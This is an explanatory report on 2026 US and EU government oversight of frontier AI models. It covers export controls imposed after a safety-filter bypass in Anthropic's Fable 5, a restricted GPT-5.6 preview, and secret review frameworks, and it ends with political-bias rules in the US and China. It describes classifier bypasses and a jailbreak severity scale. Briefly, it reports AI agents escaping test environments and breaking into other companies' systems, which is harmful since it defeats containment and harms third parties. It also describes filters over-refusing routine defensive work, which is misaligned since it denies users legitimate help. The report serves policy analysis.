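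Amazon could gain as a competitor from the loss of Anthropic's best product, but it also had $13 billion at stake as a shareholder, and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. According to people familiar with Amazon, Jassy also told Bessent that he worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. This doesn't show whether he expected an export order, and Amazon refuses to discuss the conversations.

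### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic's main defence is that weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic is the only source for these results. Its first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, mentioned minor, already known vulnerabilities but no exploit code.

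Some outside experts agree with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised on international export controls for software, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was out of line with it. Anthropic had given her the report, but her judgement is the best available from someone outside the dispute. Dozens of security specialists then signed an open letter saying that other commercial and open models could reproduce the results (CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). It is unclear how many of them had read the report.

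Officials told Politico that they had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and had "proof". One told Axios that other companies' models did not worry the administration because none surpassed Mythos. This is a serious reply to Anthropic's comparison, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, and the filters are the main barrier between the public and abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release. A flaw in those filters is worrying even if it has let through only harmless material so far.

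Anthropic answers that the hole was only in the outermost part of the barrier, where the filters block requests that are probably innocent. It says no tester has found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. But its launch announcement had disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a short initial test. SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public* reports that the institute warned against treating the time this took as a measure of the safeguards' strength. The safeguards were probably very good but certainly not perfect. If officials really wanted filters that nobody could bypass, as press accounts quoted by Herrera and Nolan suggest, they were asking for something no developer knows how to make.

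The government has not released the evidence that could settle the question. Its letter gave no details of the security concern, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Officials published neither the NSA's findings nor a risk assessment. At the July hearing, Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. But days after the president's executive order of 2 June, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

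A flaw in Fable 5's filters also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which didn't have those filters and which only vetted organisations could use. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* offers a second motive. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. If that is right, Amazon's report gave officials an occasion to take a step that part of the government already wanted, and Kessler's answer about the phone call was more or less true.

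Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, raised a third possibility, that the administration's hostility to Anthropic had driven the decision. The Pentagon dispute makes this plausible, but the evidence is weak because this case has no equivalent of the memo that Judge Lin relied on.

The two sides also dispute whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said publicly that Amodei had refused to fix the problem. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company says Anthropic never refused a fix and had received no details. A longer version of the Politico story, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), probably comes closest to what happened. It reports that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing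 the model. Officials who wanted the model offline that afternoon could easily have taken this as a refusal.

### The new filter and its cost

The order led to a change in the product. Fable 5's most important filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check whether a request or an answer looks dangerous. According to SC Media, they work in two stages: the first checks the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and the second determines what to do with anything the first flags. If the classifiers block a request or an answer, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice.

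While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It says the classifier now blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. Nobody outside Anthropic has published a test of this figure, and it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new technique. Anthropic admits that the classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes these to Opus 4.8 as well.

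Every filter of this kind sometimes misses a dangerous request and sometimes blocks a harmless one. Engineers decide how suspicious a request must look before the filter acts, and unless they build a better classifier, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Suppose users send a million coding requests, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that catches 90 of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of the other requests stops about 10,000 harmless ones. If engineers make the filter stricter, so that it catches 99 attacks but wrongly blocks 3% of the other requests, it stops nine more attacks and about 20,000 more harmless requests. The stricter setting makes sense if one missed attack could shut down a bank, but not if the attacker could get the same help from a free model.

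Cybersecurity makes the choice harder because attackers and defenders often both ask where a program is weak, and the classifier can't determine how they will use the answer. Passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 makes a false alarm less harmful, since the user still gets a competent reply, but someone who needed Fable 5 for a difficult bug has lost what they were paying for.

Anthropic had already accepted many false alarms at launch, setting the classifiers to block even requests that were probably harmless. It said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Security researchers complained immediately. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, wrote that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely connected with cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Anthropic has not said how many false alarms the new classifier added.

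The evidence that the order influenced this change is strong. On 9 June Anthropic said it hoped to narrow its filters and reduce false alarms. Three weeks later it had extended one filter to block what it still described as routine defensive work, and it presented the new safeguard as its response to the order. Even without the order, Anthropic might have blocked the technique, as developers often do when someone reports a bypass, but it would hardly have withdrawn its best model from all its customers while it did so.

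Anthropic is also the only source for what CAISI concluded. The company says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". The law firm Spencer Fane presents this as an independent finding in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), but takes it from Anthropic's announcement. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had found too weak to let foreigners use the model. CAISI could confirm or correct that account by publishing its results.

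### The terms of the return

The letter of 30 June withdrew the controls in return for three undertakings, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists from a copy seen by Reuters. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement sets out four commitments in more detail:

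- **Access before release.** For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, government partners get early access to the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic's technical staff work alongside them during the tests.
- **Information about safeguards.** Anthropic investigates significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, tells the government about them, and shares its new safeguards for testing.
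- **Joint research.** Anthropic provides dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
- **A common standard.** Anthropic works with the government and other developers on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Part of this continues nearly two years of earlier cooperation on testing, so not all of it resulted from the order. The exact terms of what Anthropic promised Lutnick remain undisclosed, so it is also unclear how closely the four commitments match them. Spencer Fane and Sobhan both report that the department reserved the right to reimpose controls if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to keep its word. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion in its lawsuit and so has a side in the matter, points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and promises no notice, hearing or appeal.

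Anthropic's other response was to propose a scale for grading jailbreaks, so that developers and officials would have a shared idea of which ones are emergencies. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and after the relaunch Anthropic published an early version. The scale has four criteria:

| Criterion | Less serious | More serious |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or common tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even an expert |
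| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. A scale like this would have given both sides something definite to argue about on 12 June. But it comes mostly from companies whose models it will grade, and the government doesn't have to use it.

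On the night of the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. At the July hearing, Congressman Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, given that the review process in the June executive order was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the process. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

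## Informal requests: GPT-5.6 and the voluntary review of new models

On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies because the White House had asked it to limit the release. No law required OpenAI to agree. The administration was then setting up what it called a voluntary review of new models, under an executive order President Trump had signed on 2 June.

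### What the executive order provides

The government was already testing some models before their release. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to this in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed. Executive Order 14409 added secret tests of hacking ability and gave the most important decision to an intelligence agency.

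Section 3 of Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold that a model must pass to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials such as the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House. The order doesn't specify a score or define the term further. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the public can't comment on the criteria, although it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

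The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. Early access is meant to help organisations such as hospitals, banks and utilities fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers have equally good tools.

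Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models. This protects developers less than it seems to, because the disclaimer applies only to section 3, while section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer who believed that officials were secretly running a licensing system would have to sue under some other law.

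### When the 30 days end

The order gives the government access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many accounts mistakenly describe the 30 days as a review before public release, including Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* explains the mistake.

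Suppose a developer wants to give its model to trusted partners on 1 September. Government access could begin as early as 2 August. The order sets no date for public release, which might follow on the same day, a month later or never. And 30 days is a maximum, so the government might have the model to itself for only a week. (An earlier draft, whose signing Trump cancelled in May, allowed 90 days, according to Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*.)

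The mistaken belief that the 30 days end with public release makes the review look more limited than it is. Under the actual text, a second stage follows with no time limit, in which officials help decide who may use the model. Just Security warns that the government and a developer could keep a model within a circle of partners indefinitely. But a developer that needs income from ordinary customers has a strong reason not to agree to that, so a delay of weeks or months is probably the more realistic risk.

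### The GPT-5.6 preview

None of this existed yet when OpenAI finished GPT-5.6. The company had been showing the model to officials for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer.

The request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both part of the White House. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who had sent Anthropic the Fable 5 letter twelve days earlier. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant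 parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. Altman told employees in a memo that OpenAI did not want to release models this way in the long term, and that he hoped for a full launch a couple of weeks later.

The government had a real security concern. The same source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and OpenAI's own results support this. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that Sol, the strongest of the three versions, was competitive with an earlier Mythos model on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to attack software, while producing about a third as much text. Sol also found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but it did not build a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI placed it below the "Critical" level in its safety rules. The case for restricting the cheaper versions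 was weaker. OpenAI described Terra, the middle version, as performing roughly as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on the market, though it reported strong gains in hacking ability for all three.

CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, the company announced that it would release all three versions to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

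There is strong evidence that the request changed the release. On 26 June Altman posted that OpenAI was launching a limited preview at the government's request "instead of the open access launch we were planning on", and the company's announcement gave the same reason. OpenAI had a motive to blame someone else for a delay that would annoy its customers. It also argued for a phased release because benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use the model, so some restrictions at launch might have been its own idea. But a list of about 20 companies that officials had checked is hard to explain without the government's involvement.

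The request affected who could use GPT-5.6 and when, but there is no sign that it changed how the model behaves. OpenAI had already spent weeks testing its own safeguards by attacking them, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip. Neither OpenAI nor CAISI has announced any changes made during the preview as a result of CAISI's tests.

### Did OpenAI need permission?

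OpenAI wrote that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part in the preview, while Axios reported that the government had approved them.

In July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission for the public launch. A White House official rejected this, saying "No such permission is required or granted," according to Axios' *Scoop* of 7 July. The official added that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, and that any tests or meetings are voluntary.

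The official's statement is legally correct. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without an act of Congress or some existing power, and the order invokes no such power. The White House also had good reason to choose its words carefully, since an official who admitted granting permission would have been claiming a power the government doesn't have. But the statement is much less convincing as an account of what happened. OpenAI wanted to launch openly in June, officials asked it not to, and it launched after their tests.

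Critics on the left and the right call this a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. The word "licensing" is slightly misleading, because a company that applies for an ordinary licence can read the criteria, get a decision with reasons and appeal against it. OpenAI could do none of these things, though it was legally free to ignore the request.

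### Why a company agrees to a request it may refuse

OpenAI gave speed as its reason, calling the preview the strongest path to wider availability in the coming weeks. This makes sense only if the company expected that refusing would take longer. The obvious example on 26 June was Fable 5, which had been offline for two weeks with no announced return date.

A company in this position has to weigh a certain small loss against a possible large one. Suppose it expects a two-week delay if it agrees, and a ten-week ban if it refuses and the government retaliates. Agreeing then loses less time on average if the company thinks the chance of retaliation is above one in five. This holds even if officials make no threats and don't intend to retaliate, so they can truthfully tell reporters that the decision belongs to the company.

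OpenAI may have had reasons besides fear to comply. It said it was working with the administration on the framework and on a repeatable process for future releases, and a company that has just refused a request is less likely to be included in that work. Just Security thinks the largest developers also benefit from such a system because it lets them borrow the state's authority and makes it harder for smaller rivals to compete. Ropes & Gray expects voluntary reviews to become a standard of care once enough companies take part, which would expose those that stay out to informal pressure and reputational damage. OpenAI may also have agreed that a model this good at finding vulnerabilities should have two more weeks of tests.

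Outsiders cannot easily separate these reasons. The most useful evidence would be a similar developer that refused a similar request, released its model and suffered no consequences, but there was no public example of this in the summer of 2026. The nearest comparison was Anthropic, which asked for more time and information about Fable 5 and received an export order the same afternoon, although that case involved a specific report of a flaw in a model already on the market.

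Smaller signs of independence would also count. OpenAI could have added a partner that officials opposed, or launched before CAISI had finished. The government could have put its request in writing with an assurance that refusing would have no consequences, or promised not to use export controls against a company merely for declining a review. Kessler, the export-control chief, did nearly the opposite in July when he reminded Congress of his bureau's powers, and later developers will have known about that reminder.

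The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the Fable 5 order as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. The order probably does have that effect, whatever officials intended. The paper accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It mainly warns that an administration with a record of punishing opponents could attach secret conditions to a release, including some about what a model may say. No evidence has emerged that this happened with GPT-5.6.

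### A framework that only the companies have seen

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the agencies completed the framework by its August deadline. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta discussed it at the White House on 4 August. The administration has kept the text private, so outsiders know only what they have learned from people who attended or heard about the briefing.

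*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. It reportedly applies to closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither condition was clearly defined. Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days of review and should do so when it is nearly ready for launch. Officials from several agencies will review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's employees have only limited use of it.

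The limit on employees' use of unreleased models would go beyond anything OpenAI accepted in June. Developers use these models internally, partly to write code and do research, so a company could lose some of its best tools for a month. But an unreleased OpenAI model had just taken part in a break-in at another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. A review limited to public launches would miss that kind of danger.

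The framework appears not to cover models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. This spares their developers a delay, but some of those developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open models that Washington worries about most. In July, while the administration was still drafting the framework, a source told Axios' *AI+ Government* that OpenAI and Anthropic had jointly proposed covering open as well as closed models. If both accounts are accurate, the two companies did not get everything they wanted, which is weak evidence against the view that they wrote the rules for themselves.

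There is a good argument for keeping the benchmarks secret, because developers could train a model to do badly on tests they had seen, and attackers could learn which skills the government considers most dangerous. An agency could do that and still publish how long a review lasts, who decides and what a company can do if it disagrees. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling", and Congresswoman Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the work publicly. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

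### The September safety pact

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a short document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, some during safety tests.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control that the signatories committed to. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor checks them again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

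Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* notes that the accord does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. An audit may therefore not be independent of the company it examines.

Unlike the June order, the pact deals with how a company supervises itself. It gives officials no early access to models and no say over a launch. The pact is public, so anyone can ask a signatory whether it has appointed an auditor, but nobody outside the August meeting can question companies about the framework's terms in the same way.

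### Reviews since the summer

Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, so by then all three of the best-known developers had shown officials at least one new model before launch. The public knows much less about the reviews that followed.

The main report is VandeHei (2026), *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published on 6 December. He writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime but approves of the government's approach to the encryption problem that prompted his article.

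If VandeHei is right, either the White House was wrong to say in July that companies alone decide when to release their models, or its practice changed soon afterwards. But his report is weak evidence. He does not name the models, say how many there were or identify his sources for this claim, and "pulled back" might partly refer to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He also does not explain whether officials rejected whole models or only particular versions or launch plans. A developer could settle much of this by stating in its system card, which reports a model's tests and risks, whether the government had asked for a delay.

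### The request to pause cryptography research

The NSA's most far-reaching known request was about research rather than a product. Encryption keeps messages and payments private by relying on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

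In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of a German news report, adds that the agency wanted only small, defined teams to continue the work, in close coordination with the NSA. The private discussions began in the summer, but the date of the request is not public. VandeHei writes that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

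In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the findings promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

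The statement announced no pause, and one sentence in it comes close to a public refusal: "Slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries" (quoted in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). The news agency AFP, which wrote that story, understood that the companies were continuing their tests. VandeHei says more cautiously that it is unclear whether all of the companies paused.

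The companies seem to have done part of what the government asked. Ekonomist's *Anthropic ve OpenAI’ın yayımlanmamış modelleri, internet güvenliğindeki zafiyetleri yakaladı* reports, from the same statement, that both companies restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and strengthened the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Restricting access resembles the NSA's request for small teams, but a company that had found a hole in the internet's security would probably take these steps without being asked, so they are weak evidence of influence. There is better evidence that the government influenced the timing and content of the disclosure, because the companies themselves describe the consultation, though they don't say what they would otherwise have published.

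The NSA had a stronger reason to intervene here than in most product launches because a method of breaking encryption, unlike a company's model, cannot be withdrawn once it has spread. The companies' answer is also serious, since researchers elsewhere may find the same weaknesses, and defenders need to know which systems to replace first. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

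This may turn out to be the missing example of a developer that refuses a request. If the companies kept working and the government did nothing about it, that would be evidence that they can refuse at least some requests. The government's early response has been friendly. The White House promoted the joint statement, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, praised the companies' cooperation. But a few days is too short a period to conclude much from, and the officials may have been satisfied with what they got.

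### Review under a statute: the European Union

The European Union reviews frontier models under a published law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before a launch, so in that respect developers have more freedom under it than OpenAI had in June.

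In other respects the EU is much stricter. A developer that ignores a formal request for information from the Commission risks a fine, whereas OpenAI could legally refuse the White House. But the developer also knows which power the Commission is using and can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Outsiders can check the statute to see whether the company was free to refuse.

The Commission's first big cases may involve the same two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg, as relayed by Reuters, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month, after they disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. The public learned of both steps through the press, so even in a system based on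 law, outsiders can see little of the early phase.

Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's authority. If the Commission goes ahead, the companies can make that argument in court.

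## Government rules on what models may say: the United States and China

The American cases so far concerned what a model can do and who may have it, but governments also try to control what models say about politics. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral, so an American developer that ignores the order risks losing government customers. In China, a developer cannot legally open a chatbot to the public until it passes a security assessment that covers political content. A new national standard for that assessment took effect in November 2025.

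### The American order on "woke AI"

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), sets two principles for the large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

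The order gives three examples of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. A third asserted that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

A buyer can test for the first two failures fairly easily, but neutrality in general is much harder to define. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI brings into a model, although a health agency might well want a summary of the research on either. A model could presumably describe that research without endorsing it, but the order doesn't explain when a description becomes dogma. Nextgov's opinion article *The Pentagon's 'woke AI' problem* (2026) calls a model without built-in biases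 an impossible objective. Markey (2025), a Democratic senator, called the policy factually baseless and "patently unconstitutional" in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive on the day of the signing.

The order also gives developers a fairly easy way to comply. It directs the White House budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation), specifications or evaluations. A developer could therefore keep some ideological judgements if it was open about them.

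### What a vendor must hand over

The budget office's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance on 11 December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It covers any LLM an agency buys, including one built into other software. It exempts models under free open-source licences, AI that a contractor uses for its own administration, and national-security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to national-security systems too.

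Agencies had to put the principles into every new LLM contract from that day, and had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They should amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office renews it.

Every vendor must supply an acceptable-use policy, guides for users, a way for users to report answers that break the principles, and a model, system or data card describing the product. Developers commonly publish most of this anyway. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask about training, system prompts, content filters and the results of political-bias tests. It can ask what the developer changed to comply with any government other than the US federal one, which would include China, the European Union and American states.

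These further requests are optional, a fact some reports omitted. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias*, for example, presents bias measurement as a general requirement. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for doing little to scrutinise existing contracts.

If a vendor's model breaks the principles, the agency gives the vendor a reasonable period to fix it. If the vendor refuses, the agency can end the contract for default and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. Agencies should also write the requirements into contracts as conditions of eligibility and payment.

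The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has proposed something stricter. The law firm Jenner & Block explains the proposal in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). A March 2026 draft called for contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that a model was unbiased. The revised draft of 17 June removes the reference to efforts, so contractors would have to ensure it. The government could run automated tests at any time without warning, and would have to reveal its benchmarks only if it acted on the results. The clause would apply to LLMs that process government data under GSA-administered contracts, but not to those built into ordinary products such as word processors.

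Even under the stricter clause, the contracting officer would have to cap the removal costs in advance. A contractor would also get written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA took comments on the proposal until 3 August.

### What the developers published

OpenAI and Anthropic both published work on political bias between the order and the memo, and neither gave the order as its reason.

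OpenAI published first, on 9 October. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) states that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and that people will only use it to explore ideas if they trust it to be objective. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, the models stayed nearly objective on neutral questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. They sometimes gave personal opinions, covered one side better or used inflammatory language. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-5 was 30% less biased than its earlier models.

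Anthropic followed on 13 November with an automated test that gives a model pairs of requests on the same subject, one from the left and one from the right, and grades how evenly it treats them. The company wanted Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth and quality. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes its admission that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". According to a summary by AllMind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Small differences between Claude and its rivals deserve little weight because Anthropic designed the test, though a competitor did score higher than Claude. The test covered American politics in single exchanges, not long conversations.

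The work behind the publication started before the order, although journalists connected the two and Fortune (2025) placed the publication in the administration's campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic had been reporting political-bias assessments for each new model since February 2025, five months before the order. OpenAI described its post as the result of months of work, and it had mentioned feedback sessions with groups across the political spectrum in an earlier post, *Intellectual freedom by design*.

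The evidence that the order changed these models is therefore weak. The order may have affected when and how prominently the companies published their results, since both sell to the government and knew that guidance was coming. Critics were also already calling chatbots left-wing before the order, so work that began earlier could still be a response to political pressure. Google and xAI have disclosed even less, and no known public statement by either company ties a change in its models to the order.

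The companies may also have influenced the government. As an example of how a vendor might test for bias, Vought's memo gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", a method Anthropic had published four weeks earlier. The match could be a coincidence, because paired prompts are an obvious method. But when a developer is the first to publish a workable test, its customers may well adopt it.

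### How a Chinese chatbot gets registered

China's rules for public chatbots come from the Interim Measures of 2023, which *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes as an extension of the country's internet censorship. Generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion, promote separatism or harm the nation's image. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before opening the service to the public.

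A company that trains, fine-tunes or hosts its own model needs a full filing, while one whose app only calls an already filed model needs just a simpler registration (AppInChina, *What is China's AIGC Filing?*). The local CAC office handles that registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. For a full filing, the company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*).

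The company then prepares its evidence under national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. The Georgetown research centre CSET has translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks, eight of which concern "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations, people's rights and the accuracy of specialised services.

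To prepare, the company first checks its training data. It samples each source before collecting from it and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It samples again after collection and filters everything before training. It also builds a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and updates it every week.

Next, the company writes three banks of test questions, updates them at least monthly, and runs the model on samples from each:

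| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety, covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

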